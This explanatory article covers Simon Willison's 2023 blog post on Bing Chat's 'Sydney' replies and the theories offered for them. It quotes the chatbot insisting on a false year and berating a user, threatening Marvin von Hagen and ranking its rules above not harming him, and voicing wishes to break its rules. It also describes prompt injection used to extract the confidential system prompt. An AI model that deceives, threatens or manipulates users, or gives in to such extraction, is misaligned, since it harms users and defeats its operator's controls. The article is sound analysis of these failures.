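# Simon Willison's February 2023 post on Bing Chat's "Sydney" behavior

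## What Bing Chat said and how Willison reported it

The blog post *Bing: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first"*, by the programmer Simon Willison, collects hostile, false and distressed-sounding replies from Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Willison published it on 15 February, eight days after the launch. He had not used the chatbot himself and worked from conversations that other people had posted on Reddit and Twitter. He also included the hidden instructions that users had got the program to reveal, and suggested an initial explanation of what had gone wrong.

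Willison co-created Django, a framework for building websites, as the host of his talk *Catching Up on the Weird World of LLMs* noted when introducing him. He also named prompt injection, in which text gets an AI model to follow someone else's instructions instead of its operator's. Willison (2024) dates the term to 12 September 2022 in *Notes from Bing Chat*. The Economist, in a passage Willison quoted on his blog, credits him "and others" with coining it independently. As Willison explained in *Open Questions for AI Engineering*, the weakness arises because developers join their own instructions and a stranger's text into one input, and the stranger's text may contain instructions too.

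On 7 February Microsoft (2023) announced a version of Bing that could search the web, summarize what it found and discuss the results, with links to its sources. It ran on a new OpenAI model, which Microsoft described only as "next-generation" and more powerful than OpenAI's ChatGPT. The model was GPT-4, which OpenAI announced a month later. Anyone could try a few sample queries, but the full chatbot went to a limited group of testers, and everyone else joined a waiting list. Within about a week a Microsoft executive put the list at "multiple millions" of people, according to *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Day.

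A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot uses those predictions to write its side of a conversation, and a turn is one user message and the reply to it. Developers can shape the replies by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate replies and developers train the model to produce more like the ones rated highly. It takes less work to put hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. The system prompt, the conversation and any search results must all fit in the context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Even a carefully trained model will sometimes make up a false statement and present it as fact. Most people call this hallucination,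 but Willison often prefers "confabulation."

Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot was Sydney. Users who discovered the name soon used it for the erratic persona they saw in some conversations.

### The argument over the year

Willison took his first conversation from the Reddit user Curious_Evolver, who had posted it under the title "the customer service of the new bing chat is amazing." The user asked where Avatar was showing that day. After the user specified *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened in December 2022, the chatbot replied that the film was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the date, the chatbot correctly gave it as 12 February 2023 but still said the premiere was in the future.

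So far, the chatbot had only made a mistake in comparing two dates. The user then asked how 2022 could be in the future if the year was 2023. The chatbot accepted the logic, but resolved the contradiction by retracting the one thing it had right, that the year was 2023. It apologized and said the year was 2022.

In the same reply, the chatbot said the user would have to wait about ten months for the film. All its later replies relied on the false year. When the user insisted that it was 2023, the chatbot suggested checking the date on a device and added, with a smiling emoji, "Please trust me, I'm Bing, and I know the date." The user answered that the phone showed 2023, and the chatbot suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or perhaps a virus.

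As the user kept disputing the year, the chatbot began to criticize the user, first as "unreasonable and stubborn" and then as "wrong, confused, and rude." One line became famous: "You have not been a good user. I have been a good Bing." When the user asked what would help, the chatbot offered three choices: admit the mistake and apologize, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude." Otherwise, it would end the conversation itself. Below this message, the interface displayed buttons for the first two choices.

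### The missing memory

In the second conversation, also from Reddit, a user called yaosio asked the chatbot whether it could remember their previous session. It could not, because Bing Chat kept no memory between sessions, but it said that it stored all its conversations and could recall them on request. When the user accepted the offer, the chatbot displayed an empty box in place of the old conversation.

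After the user remarked on the emptiness, the chatbot wrote that there must be a problem with its memory and asked for help recovering what had been lost. The user asked how this made it feel. It answered "sad and scared," then wrote a long series of sentences, nearly all beginning "I feel sad because" or "I feel scared because." When the user explained that Microsoft had designed it this way, the chatbot replied with a series of questions, including "Why do I have to be Bing Search?"

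Willison put this exchange under the heading "It suffered an existential crisis," but wrote that it was crucial to recognize that "this is not an AI having an existential crisis." He described it as a language model that had absorbed "far too much schlocky science fiction" and was predicting the next piece of text. The transcript fits that reading in at least one respect. The chatbot had no stored conversations to lose, so it confabulated the memory and then the loss that began its distress.

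Eleanor Pringle had already described both exchanges in Fortune the day before Willison's post, in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (2023). Willison quoted them at much greater length, which helps because the escalation is hard to see in excerpts.

### The Sydney document and the reply to von Hagen

The document that provoked the third conversation appeared to be Bing Chat's system prompt. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used prompt injection to get Bing Chat to print it the day after the launch, as reported in Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). On 9 February Willison (2023) quoted several of its rules on his blog, crediting Liu. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Munich, used a different message to get a longer version and posted it on Twitter, and Willison reproduced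 that version in full.

The Sydney document, as people called it, lists statements about how "Sydney" behaves. Sydney introduces itself as Bing, identifies as "Bing Search" and not as an assistant, and does not disclose the name Sydney. A large part of the document is about searching. Sydney should search the web whenever a user wants information, may run up to three searches per turn, and should add no facts of its own when the results fall short. The document says the model's built-in knowledge ends sometime in 2021. It also tells Sydney to suggest a few next messages for the user after every reply, which probably explains the apology button in the Avatar conversation. The safety rules cover harmful requests, copyrighted text and jokes that could hurt a group of people. The last rule tells Sydney to refuse anyone who asks to see or change the rules, because they are "confidential and permanent."

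Willison noticed a style instruction that Sydney's responses should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging." He half-seriously suggested that it explained the whole affair.

Willison considered the possibility that Bing Chat had invented its system prompt, as language models can. He discounted it because several people had obtained practically the same text by different routes. This is a good argument, since a model that made up its instructions afresh each time would be unlikely to produce the same ones. Microsoft also confirmed that the rules were real, as BGR reported.

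Five days after posting the rules, von Hagen was joking with friends about what AIs thought of each of them and decided to ask Bing Chat, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. In the version Willison printed, von Hagen gave his name and asked what the chatbot knew about him and its honest opinion of him. He also asked which mattered more, protecting its rules from him or not harming him. That question already treated the two as conflicting and von Hagen as a threat to the rules.

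The chatbot ran two web searches, one for his name and one for "Bing Chat." The results, which included his tweets about the rules, became part of the text the model used to compose its answer. Willison (2023), in *I talked about Bing and tried to explain language models*, later described this as a loophole in the chatbot's forgetfulness, because it kept nothing from earlier sessions but could find what people had written about them online.

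In its reply, Bing Chat gave von Hagen's university and the size of his Twitter following. It called him curious and intelligent, "but also a potential threat to my integrity and safety," and accused him of hacking. It answered the forced choice by saying, "My rules are more important than not harming you." The sentence in Willison's title came shortly after. Bing Chat ended by warning that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again, and added a smiling emoji.

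The title quotes only the first half of the post's most alarming sentence. The second half adds another exception, for users who request content "harmful to yourself or others." In that case, the chatbot said, it would perform the task with a disclaimer, summarize the search results harmlessly, or carry out a similar but harmless task. All three options come nearly word for word from Microsoft's safety rules in the Sydney document. The only concrete action the chatbot threatened in the reply was to report the user to the authorities.

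Outlets quoted different words from this episode, probably because Marvin von Hagen asked more than once, not because anyone fabricated a reply. *ChatGPT in Microsoft Bing threatens user* (Adorno, 2023) mentions two screenshots and quotes a milder reply, in which the chatbot does "not want to harm you" but does not want to be harmed by him either. TIME quotes the same reply. Von Hagen's summary on the forum LessWrong evidently drew on two replies, since the phrase "integrity and confidentiality" comes from the milder one and the line about rules mattering more comes from the text Willison printed. The Washington Post report and Tangermann, in *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, quote another reply, in which the chatbot describes him as a threat to "my security and privacy" and says it would probably choose its own survival over his.

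### How good the evidence was

Willison had been on the waiting list for Bing Chat and did not report that he "finally got access" until 24 February, in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023). A television host who interviewed him three days after the post introduced the threatening conversation as his own, and he corrected her on air, saying it had happened to "a chap called Marvin."

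Willison openly enjoyed the material. He thought Bing Chat might be among the "most hilariously inappropriate applications of AI" so far, picked out two of its lines for T-shirts, and said he had been laughing all day. His section headings describe the chatbot as gaslighting and threatening people, and a reader who skimmed them could easily miss the warning about predicted text underneath.

Willison considered whether the screenshots were real. He wrote that the Avatar exchange "looks like a prank," but gave three reasons for thinking it was not: it resembled other examples that were emerging, the Reddit user's comment history looked like an ordinary person's, and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and whom Willison considered very reliable, had seen similar patterns firsthand. For the memory conversation, he relied only on its resemblance to other examples and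 called himself "reasonably confident."

Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. Resemblance is weak evidence by itself, because a prankster would copy whatever was already going around. An ordinary comment history makes a planned hoax less likely but cannot show that a transcript is complete. Thompson's account is stronger evidence because it describes his own sessions. He reported in Stratechery that the chatbot told him he was not a good person and that it would block him.

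Thompson found that reusing other people's prompts "never seems to work." This doesn't necessarily count against the screenshots, because such chatbots can answer the same message differently at different times, and Microsoft was updating the service during those days. When Thompson asked about von Hagen, the first answers were that he seemed friendly and that his tweets were no bother. The revenge fantasies came after Thompson told the chatbot to pretend that its rules did not apply. His evidence supports the claim that Bing Chat could produce hostile text at length, but does little to show whether a question about cinema times would prompt it. Thompson linked to Willison for an overview of the strange replies, and Willison cited Thompson as a reason to believe them, but these citations alone don't corroborate either article.

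Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware attack, provided better support for the Avatar exchange. After seeing the Reddit post, he asked Bing Chat about the second Black Panther film, released in November 2022. The chatbot told him that the film was not out and that the date was 14 February 2022, then called him "confused or delusional." PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted* printed the exchange, though its writer still refused to take the Reddit screenshots at face value. According to Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023), many other users had the same argument with the chatbot about the year.

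The Washington Post was more cautious than Willison. It called the Avatar conversation "alleged" and said it could not independently verify the screenshots it described. When Fortune showed the replies to a Microsoft spokesperson, the company said the system "may make mistakes" during the preview and did not call the replies fake, though a company might answer that way without having checked anything.

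All this makes it very likely that Bing Chat argued about the year and produced hostile replies. The evidence for the exact wording of the Avatar and memory conversations still comes from two pseudonymous Reddit users. Even if the screenshots were genuine, Willison could not have learned from them how common such replies were, because people post the conversations that go wrong.

Five days after the post, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) linked to a complaint that a user in India had posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. The user said the chatbot had told them "I am perfect and superior" and had refused all feedback. Fortune (2023) could not confirm those replies either, and Microsoft said that the Sydney it had been testing in India since late 2020 used earlier models. But the complaint was posted eleven weeks before the launch, so the user cannot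 have been imitating the February screenshots.

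## Explanations of the hostile replies

OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had been open to the public since the end of November 2022, also made things up, but it seldom threatened or scolded anyone unless a user set out to trick it. Willison and several others who tried to explain Bing Chat's behavior started from this contrast. It is a good test of their theories because both chatbots were language models, so being a language model cannot by itself explain Bing Chat's hostility.

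### Instructions in place of training

OpenAI had used RLHF on ChatGPT, and Willison assumed that Microsoft had done the same for Bing Chat until he saw the Sydney document. Its long list of instructions made him think that "maybe they didn't." He speculated that Microsoft might have just described the behavior it wanted, attached the description to OpenAI's new model "and let it loose."

Willison said he was only beginning to form this theory. He treated the leaked document as evidence of how Microsoft had built the chatbot. He did not argue that the leak had caused the hostile replies in general, though the chatbot found von Hagen's tweets about the rules before it threatened him.

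RLHF changes the model itself, so its effects carry into every conversation. A system prompt is only more text for the model to process, and the user's messages can weaken its effect. If a conversation starts to look like a quarrel or a science fiction story, a page or two of instructions may not stop the model from continuing it that way. Willison didn't make this argument, but it is the best case for his theory. It would also connect the theory to his remark about "schlocky science fiction," since the model would have learned the material from those stories and Microsoft would have done too little to keep it out of the replies.

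A chatbot can have both a system prompt and RLHF, as ChatGPT did. BGR noted that OpenAI had similar rules for its own chatbot. The Sydney document therefore can't show that Microsoft skipped RLHF.

Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine, and its director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, called them "part of an evolving list of controls." TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reported that the company had also confirmed the code name. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety measures published that April, called the system prompt a "metaprompt." Its sample line, "communicate in the user's language of choice," closely resembles a rule in the Sydney document.

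Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that the real prompt would have "some few-shots," meaning sample exchanges for the model to imitate. The leaked prompt had none, so some readers concluded that it was fake. It was more likely incomplete, especially since another user reported getting the chatbot to print a sample conversation with somebody labeled "Human A."

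Parakhin also mentioned a forthcoming "Prompt v96" that would change the chatbot's tone of voice. To Willison, this seemed to confirm his hunch that a prompt controlled much of its behavior. The remark shows that Microsoft was using prompts to adjust the tone and had revised them many times, but it is not evidence either way about whether Microsoft had also used RLHF.

### Long conversations

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, Microsoft blamed "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions." It said such sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes replied in the tone people used with it. Microsoft said this took "a lot of prompting," so most users would never see it.

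Parakhin attributed the hostile replies to a "tagging issue." A language model processes a conversation as one continuous text, with labels to mark who is speaking, and he said that in long conversations the model mixed up who had said what. In a tweet that Willison quoted, he described users who wrote "super-rude or strange statements" for several turns, until the model "starts predicting what user would say next instead of replying." After several angry messages from a user, the most likely next message from that user is also angry, and the chatbot would send it as its own.

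This would explain why the hostility grew as a conversation went on, and how Microsoft could have missed it. According to Parakhin, most conversations lasted one to three turns, and the team had only recently discovered the problem with long ones. Microsoft had tested the chatbot with a model that played the user, based on templates written by its staff. Parakhin admitted that the model was less creative in this role than real people and "very nice by default." A polite simulated user would rarely start the kind of fight he described.

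The Avatar conversation shows some signs of mirroring, but mirroring explains the chatbot's stubbornness better than its insults. When the user wrote "you are wrong trust me on this one," the chatbot replied that it was not wrong and added, "Trust me on this one." But the chatbot also called the user rude, although the user had been fairly mild, offering to give reasons and professing good intentions. A model predicting the user's next message should have produced something friendlier.

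Conversation length is an even weaker explanation for the replies in Willison's post. He quoted or described about a dozen user messages from the Avatar exchange, and the chatbot was complaining about wasted time by the eighth. He called these highlights, so he may have left some messages out. In the memory conversation, the chatbot began to sound panicked in its answer to the third message shown.

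The chatbot threatened von Hagen in reply to a single question, very probably in its first message. A screenshot can hide earlier turns, but the reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing," an introduction that the Sydney document reserves for the start of a conversation. Long sessions may well have made hostile replies more common, but were not required for them. TechRadar thought the threat probably came from a clash with the chatbot's rules. That explanation fits this case better than session length does, given the choice that von Hagen's question posed.

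In an update on 17 February, Willison suggested that the hostile replies might start in long conversations, when the original rules "scrolled out of the context window." The rules were in the system prompt, which comes first, so they would be lost first if the software dropped the oldest text to make room.

Microsoft's April description of the system counts against Willison's explanation. Microsoft wrote that for each user message, the system sent the model the message, the metaprompt, "recent conversation history" and the top search results. If it already worked that way in February, old messages would have dropped out while the rules in the metaprompt stayed. The rules also can't have dropped out in von Hagen's case, because the chatbot repeated several of them almost word for word. They could still have lost influence as the conversation grew, but that is a different problem from the one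 Willison proposed.

### A character suggested by the conversation

If a single message was enough to prompt hostile replies, its content must matter a good deal. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. The system prompt briefly sketches the character, and the conversation adds to the sketch or overwrites it. A user can therefore lead the chatbot into playing a very different character, sometimes without meaning to.

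The roles the chatbot can play come from its training text, which includes novels, screenplays and forum arguments. One of the most familiar is the AI that attacks people to protect itself. Von Hagen's question and the search results about him resembled the start of such a story, and the chatbot continued it. On this view, there is "no-one at home," in the authors' words, and the threat does not reveal a hidden personality with its own plans.

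Shanahan and colleagues discussed the von Hagen exchange and cited Willison's post for the chatbot's line about choosing its own survival, although the post prints a different reply. They argued that a model keeps a range of possible characters open, rather than settling on one in advance, and that each new piece of text narrows the range. The existence of several replies fits this account rather well.

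They illustrated this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot that offers to think of an object does not pick one. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. In the same way, von Hagen could get a mild reply on one attempt and a menacing one on another from the same underlying model.

Willison's science fiction remark comes close to this, but he did not use the term role-play, and he was writing more about what the model had absorbed in training than about how a conversation shapes its replies. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever premise their partner offers and build on it. Its example is the conversation in which Bing Chat declared its love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose.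 Roose had asked the chatbot to describe its "shadow self," the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people repress, and it replied with a speech about breaking its rules.

McGregor wrote that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech online could explain every reply in that transcript. But almost any sentence fits those statistics, so it is hard to see what reply could have contradicted his explanation. The role-play account has a similar weakness. It works well for identifying which character a chatbot was playing afterwards, but it doesn't predict when the chatbot will stop playing the helpful one.

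Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure this. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internals researchers can inspect. Each model played 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts per character. The researchers averaged the model's activations, the large sets of numbers its network produces as it writes, for each character and for its ordinary assistant persona. They then subtracted the average of all the characters from the assistant's average to get a direction, the "Assistant Axis." A model's position along this axis indicates how close it is to its usual persona.

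They then had other AI models act as users and hold 100 conversations on each of four subjects, which were coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed near the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted far from it in the emotional and philosophical conversations, whichever of three AI systems played the user.

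The researchers also tested how well the content of a user's message predicted the next reply's position on the axis. The content accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They concluded that the latest message mattered more than the model's previous position. Questions about the model's own nature or experiences tended to pull it away, as did emotional confessions.

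This helps explain why Bing Chat could go wrong so early in a conversation. The question about how memory loss made it feel and von Hagen's question about its rules both resemble the messages that caused drift. Conversation length could still matter indirectly, because people write things in the middle of a long conversation that they wouldn't write at the start.

To check that the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues prevented two of the models from moving too far from the assistant end. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that asked for a dangerous character, with no loss on tests of ability. In Gemma, the main differences between characters were nearly the same before and after assistant training, which supports the claim that the characters come from the original training text.

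The experiment has limits as evidence about Bing Chat. None of the three models was GPT-4. The conversations that measured drift included no search results or system prompt, and none of their four subjects was an argument over a fact. Distance from the assistant persona is also different from hostility. The researchers found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from that persona, though the demon gave more harmful answers.

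### A new model in a hurry

Role-play doesn't explain why Bing Chat behaved differently from ChatGPT, which was also playing a character. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made the most detailed attempt to explain the difference. Willison (2023) linked to it on 19 February and said it matched some of his own suspicions.

Gwern proposed that Bing Chat ran on an early GPT-4 that had never gone through RLHF. Microsoft launched Bing Chat about two and a half months after ChatGPT's release. RLHF is slow and difficult, and Gwern doubted that OpenAI would hand over the user feedback and paid ratings it had spent years collecting. An engineer with so little time would instead fine-tune the model on sample conversations, which is much easier.

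Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a model to imitate good conversations but gives it little practice recovering from its own bad replies. Once the model writes something strange, that text becomes part of what it has to continue, and the next reply is likely to be stranger. RLHF works on the model's own replies, so raters can mark down the strange ones. Gwern thought this was why ChatGPT returned to normal after an odd exchange and Bing Chat kept getting worse. He also took Bing Chat's repetitiveness as a sign that it had not been trained with RLHF, because human raters dislike repetition. One example of this repetitiveness is the long run of "I feel sad because" sentences in the memory conversation.

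Web search could make the hostile behavior worse. As people posted the chatbot's strangest replies online, searches about Sydney would add descriptions of those replies to the model's input, making it more likely to behave as described.

Microsoft later confirmed that Bing Chat used GPT-4 and that search results went into the model's input. Sarah Bird, who led its responsible-AI engineering, had said in the launch presentation that the company was working with OpenAI to improve the model "through fine-tuning." Gwern noticed that she never mentioned RLHF. But many researchers use "fine-tuning" for any further training, including RLHF, so the omission is only weak evidence that the model was trained without it.

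A 2023 Wall Street Journal report gave stronger support to the idea of a rush. Citing unnamed people, it said OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year about releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training, because it would take time to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses." Microsoft went ahead anyway. Gwern treated this as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, but the passages he quoted do not specify what training was missing. The warning would make just as much sense if the model had received some RLHF and needed more.

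Gwern's other main evidence was a remark by Parakhin on 1 March. When someone asked what changed between the chatbot's new modes, Parakhin mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" along with different prompts. Gwern inferred that RLHF was a recent addition. The remark shows that Microsoft had models with RLHF by the beginning of March, but not what the company was using two weeks earlier. Gwern later added a note to his comment that the absence of RLHF "has now been confirmed," but Microsoft had confirmed only that the model was GPT-4.

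Writing in Communications of the ACM, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus discussed four explanations from Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. Microsoft might have released the new model with no safeguards, found its filter too annoying for a search engine, switched the filter off to learn what would go wrong, or trusted that the prompt would be enough. The last of these is close to Willison's theory. Marcus added that Microsoft might have tried to reuse RLHF work from the older model and found that it did not carry over to the new one, a possibility that Gwern's theory left out. He compared this to a DeepMind program that played Atari games very well until somebody moved the paddle a few pixels. A failed transfer could produce the same replies as no RLHF at all, so nobody could tell from the transcripts which had happened.

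The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected examples of the chatbot's behavior in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (February 2023). By "misaligned" he meant that the chatbot was not behaving as Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. He was surprised at how poor the fine-tuning seemed and wrote that he did not know why. His "scary hypothesis" was that Bing Chat ran on a larger model than ChatGPT, and that such failures are harder to remove from more capable models. If so, the problem would get worse with each new generation of models, even at companies that did not rush.

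Hubinger based this on *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 study he had worked on, in which larger models were more likely to express a desire to preserve themselves. The study complicates the argument for RLHF because, as Shanahan and colleagues pointed out, some forms of RLHF made models express this desire more often. It is also an awkward fit for Bing Chat because the larger models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, which Bing Chat did not do in the Avatar conversation.

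ChatGPT provides the best evidence against a strong version of Hubinger's hypothesis. OpenAI trained GPT-4 further and began offering it through ChatGPT in March 2023. When Shanahan and colleagues asked that version in May why it used the word "I," it calmly answered that this was a linguistic convention and not a sign of consciousness. GPT-4's capability evidently did not prevent OpenAI from training it to behave much better than Bing Chat had in February. That training may still have taken more work than a smaller model would have needed, but neither company has published the details of Bing Chat's training that would settle the question.

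## How far the post spread and what Microsoft did

Most people who opened Willison's post did so within two days of its publication, before most of these explanations had appeared. Many early readers came from Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. The post stayed at the top of the site for a full day and became the 18th most popular in the site's history. The same day, Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, linked to it with the comment "Might need a bit more polish."

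Willison (2023) published his traffic figures in *Analytics* on 17 February. By then the post had drawn 959,000 unique visitors, and Twitter reported 30.4 million views of Musk's tweet, a number Willison attributed partly to recent changes in Twitter's algorithm. Twitter had sent 721,000 of the visitors. Another 132,000 came directly, a category that included people arriving from the social network Mastodon. Hacker News sent 49,500, and Facebook, the next largest source, sent about 13,000. By 24 February the total had passed a million.

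Willison assumed that nearly all the Twitter visitors came from Musk's tweet. If so, about 2.4 percent of the tweet's views led to a visit. He also wrote that Hacker News brought in 18 percent as much traffic as Musk, but by his numbers it was about 7 percent. Direct traffic was 18 percent of the Twitter figure, so he probably used the wrong line of his list.

The company that served advertisements on the blog saw the same surge. Fischer, in *What Happens When Elon Musk Tweets A Link To Your Service*, reported that requests across its network quadrupled, and that so many came from iPhones that the staff briefly suspected an attack. About 90 percent of the network's usual audience used desktops or laptops, but more than 80 percent of the visitors to Willison's post used phones, which suggests that Musk had sent him a much broader public than the programmers who usually read him. These figures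 don't show how many visitors finished the post, which was nearly 5,000 words long.

### Television and the press

NewsNation, an American cable news channel, interviewed Willison live on 18 February. The host, Natasha Zouves, knew him from a fellowship at Stanford and contacted him after the post went viral. He hoped to "offset the science fiction aspects of the story a little," and it helped that the channel showed a slide of the chatbot's declarations of love to Kevin Roose. In them, "You're married, but you're not happy" led to "You're married, but you're not satisfied," and Willison cited this repetition as an example of a program choosing the obvious next sentence.

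When Zouves asked whether people should worry, Willison said the chatbot could not actually blackmail anyone or steal nuclear secrets. He was more concerned about what it might talk people into. For example, it could reinforce a conspiracy theorist's beliefs, and that person might then do something terrible. He had not raised this danger in the post.

Some of the press coverage clearly drew on Willison. Boing Boing reprinted the von Hagen exchange along with his reaction to it, though it misspelled his name. The other examples are harder to trace to him. ABC 17 News (2023) credited the Avatar argument to Reddit, and Fortune had described it before Willison did. When a podcast host read out lines from the same argument, Roose called "I have been a good Bing" an "instant iconic line," according to The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023). The post certainly helped make the line famous,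 but other sources did too.

### From the first reports to the chat limits

Ars Technica reported on the leaked instructions on 10 February. On 14 February it reported that Bing Chat reacted badly when users showed it the first article. Roose had his conversation with the chatbot that night, the day before Willison's post came out. He had seen other people's screenshots and wanted to test its limits himself.

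The conversation lasted about two hours. After Roose asked about its "shadow self," the chatbot said it wanted to steal nuclear secrets and release a deadly virus. It spent roughly the last third of the conversation declaring its love for him. When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then returned to talking about love, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

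Roose took this to Microsoft before publishing. On Wednesday, 15 February, the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." Scott also said Microsoft might experiment with limiting conversation length, according to Mollman's *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (2023). Willison's post and Musk's tweet appeared the same day.

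Microsoft published its blog post about the first week of testing that night, as GeekWire reported. The company blamed long sessions and said it might add a tool for starting over, but did not yet announce a limit. Roose's column came out the next morning, and the New York Times put the story on its front page. On Friday, 17 February, Microsoft capped Bing Chat at 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day. Roose remembered an earlier limit of about 11 replies, though Microsoft did not mention one in its announcement.

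Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. Users noticed at once that the chatbot would no longer talk about itself, a change the announcement left out. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* listed this change with the two caps. The chatbot now answered questions about its feelings or its rules with a stock reply beginning "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation."

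Microsoft's five-turn cap would have ended the Avatar argument around the point where the chatbot asked the user to trust it about the date, before the insults began. The cap would have done little about the other two conversations, which went wrong sooner, but the chatbot's later refusal to discuss itself would probably have blocked both.

Many users hated the changes and complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized" the chatbot, a word that Futurism and Ars Technica both used. Even Lesley Stahl of CBS, who had found Sydney chilling, told Microsoft's president that the chatbot had been "loads of fun" before and now was not. Within five days, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge* that users wanted longer chats, and it began raising the limits. Later increases appear in Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), Endicott's *Bing Chat now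 supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (2023), and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| By 22 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15, then 20 | 150, then 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

In February Microsoft had said that trouble began in sessions of 15 or more questions. A month later it allowed conversations of that length, and by June it allowed twice as many turns. Microsoft must have thought that something other than short sessions was now controlling the chatbot's behavior. Parakhin had called the new "Prompt v96" a prerequisite for raising the limit. When Microsoft raised the cap to 10, Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president who had presented the new Bing at its launch, credited "steady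 progress" by the engineers.

### Whether the post influenced Microsoft

There is no known direct evidence that Willison's post contributed to Microsoft's limits on Bing Chat. Microsoft did not name Willison or his post in its February announcements, and neither did the executives who discussed the episode in interviews with NPR and CBS. No Microsoft employee is known to have described the post as a reason for the limits.

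There is circumstantial evidence that Microsoft knew of the post. Hundreds of thousands of people opened it in the two days before Microsoft capped the length of Bing chats, so someone working on Bing very likely saw it. Within hours of Musk's tweet, Microsoft published a blog post about Bing's first week, in which it thanked people for "writing and blogging about your experience." It also promised to give the model four times as much source data for questions about topics such as financial reports. Willison had complained about invented financial figures in Microsoft's launch demonstration.

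None of this evidence is very strong. Willison had no experience of Bing Chat to blog about yet, and his examples of financial errors came from Dmitri Brereton, who had published them first. Microsoft's post drew on a week of usage data from 169 countries, so the company had probably started work on it before Musk's tweet. In the sentence where Microsoft thanks the bloggers, it also mentions "a few 2 hour chat sessions." Roose's conversation lasted two hours, and Scott had discussed it with him that day.

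Parakhin is the clearest link between Willison and the Bing team. He gave his explanation of the rude messages in a Twitter conversation with Willison, who quoted it on 24 February. A senior executive was therefore willing to discuss the problem with Willison a week after the cap, but this doesn't show that the post helped bring the cap about.

The evidence for Roose's influence is much better. In CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, Stahl asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about the persona that Roose and others had found. Smith said it had "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of a kind of conversation Microsoft had not anticipated, and that "by the next evening, that was no longer possible." One of the fixes he described was limiting the number of questions. Stahl had mentioned Roose by name, so Smith may only have been answering her question. He also made Microsoft's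 response sound a little faster than it was, since Roose had gone to the company at least two days before the cap. But a company worried about a two-hour conversation would be expected to limit conversation length, and Scott had already suggested such a limit to Roose on the day Willison's post appeared.

Fortune had also shown Microsoft some of the hostile replies by 14 February. The chatbot called the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien ugly and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. NPR wrote that such incidents put Microsoft's executives on "high alert." *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* (Reuters, 2023) linked the cap to media reports in general. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) quoted a spokesperson who said the company had updated the service several times "in response to user feedback."

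Musk's tweet made the post one of the most widely seen accounts of the problem, and the post may have added to the pressure on Microsoft. Microsoft would very likely have imposed the limits without the post.

### The complaint from India

Microsoft could have acted earlier if it had understood the November 2022 complaint from India. The user, posting as Deepa Gupta, had compared Sydney to a robot called Sophia and then threatened to report its rudeness. The chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, credits Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, with discovering the thread. Schmidt posted about it on Mastodon on 20 February 2023, the day Willison linked to it.

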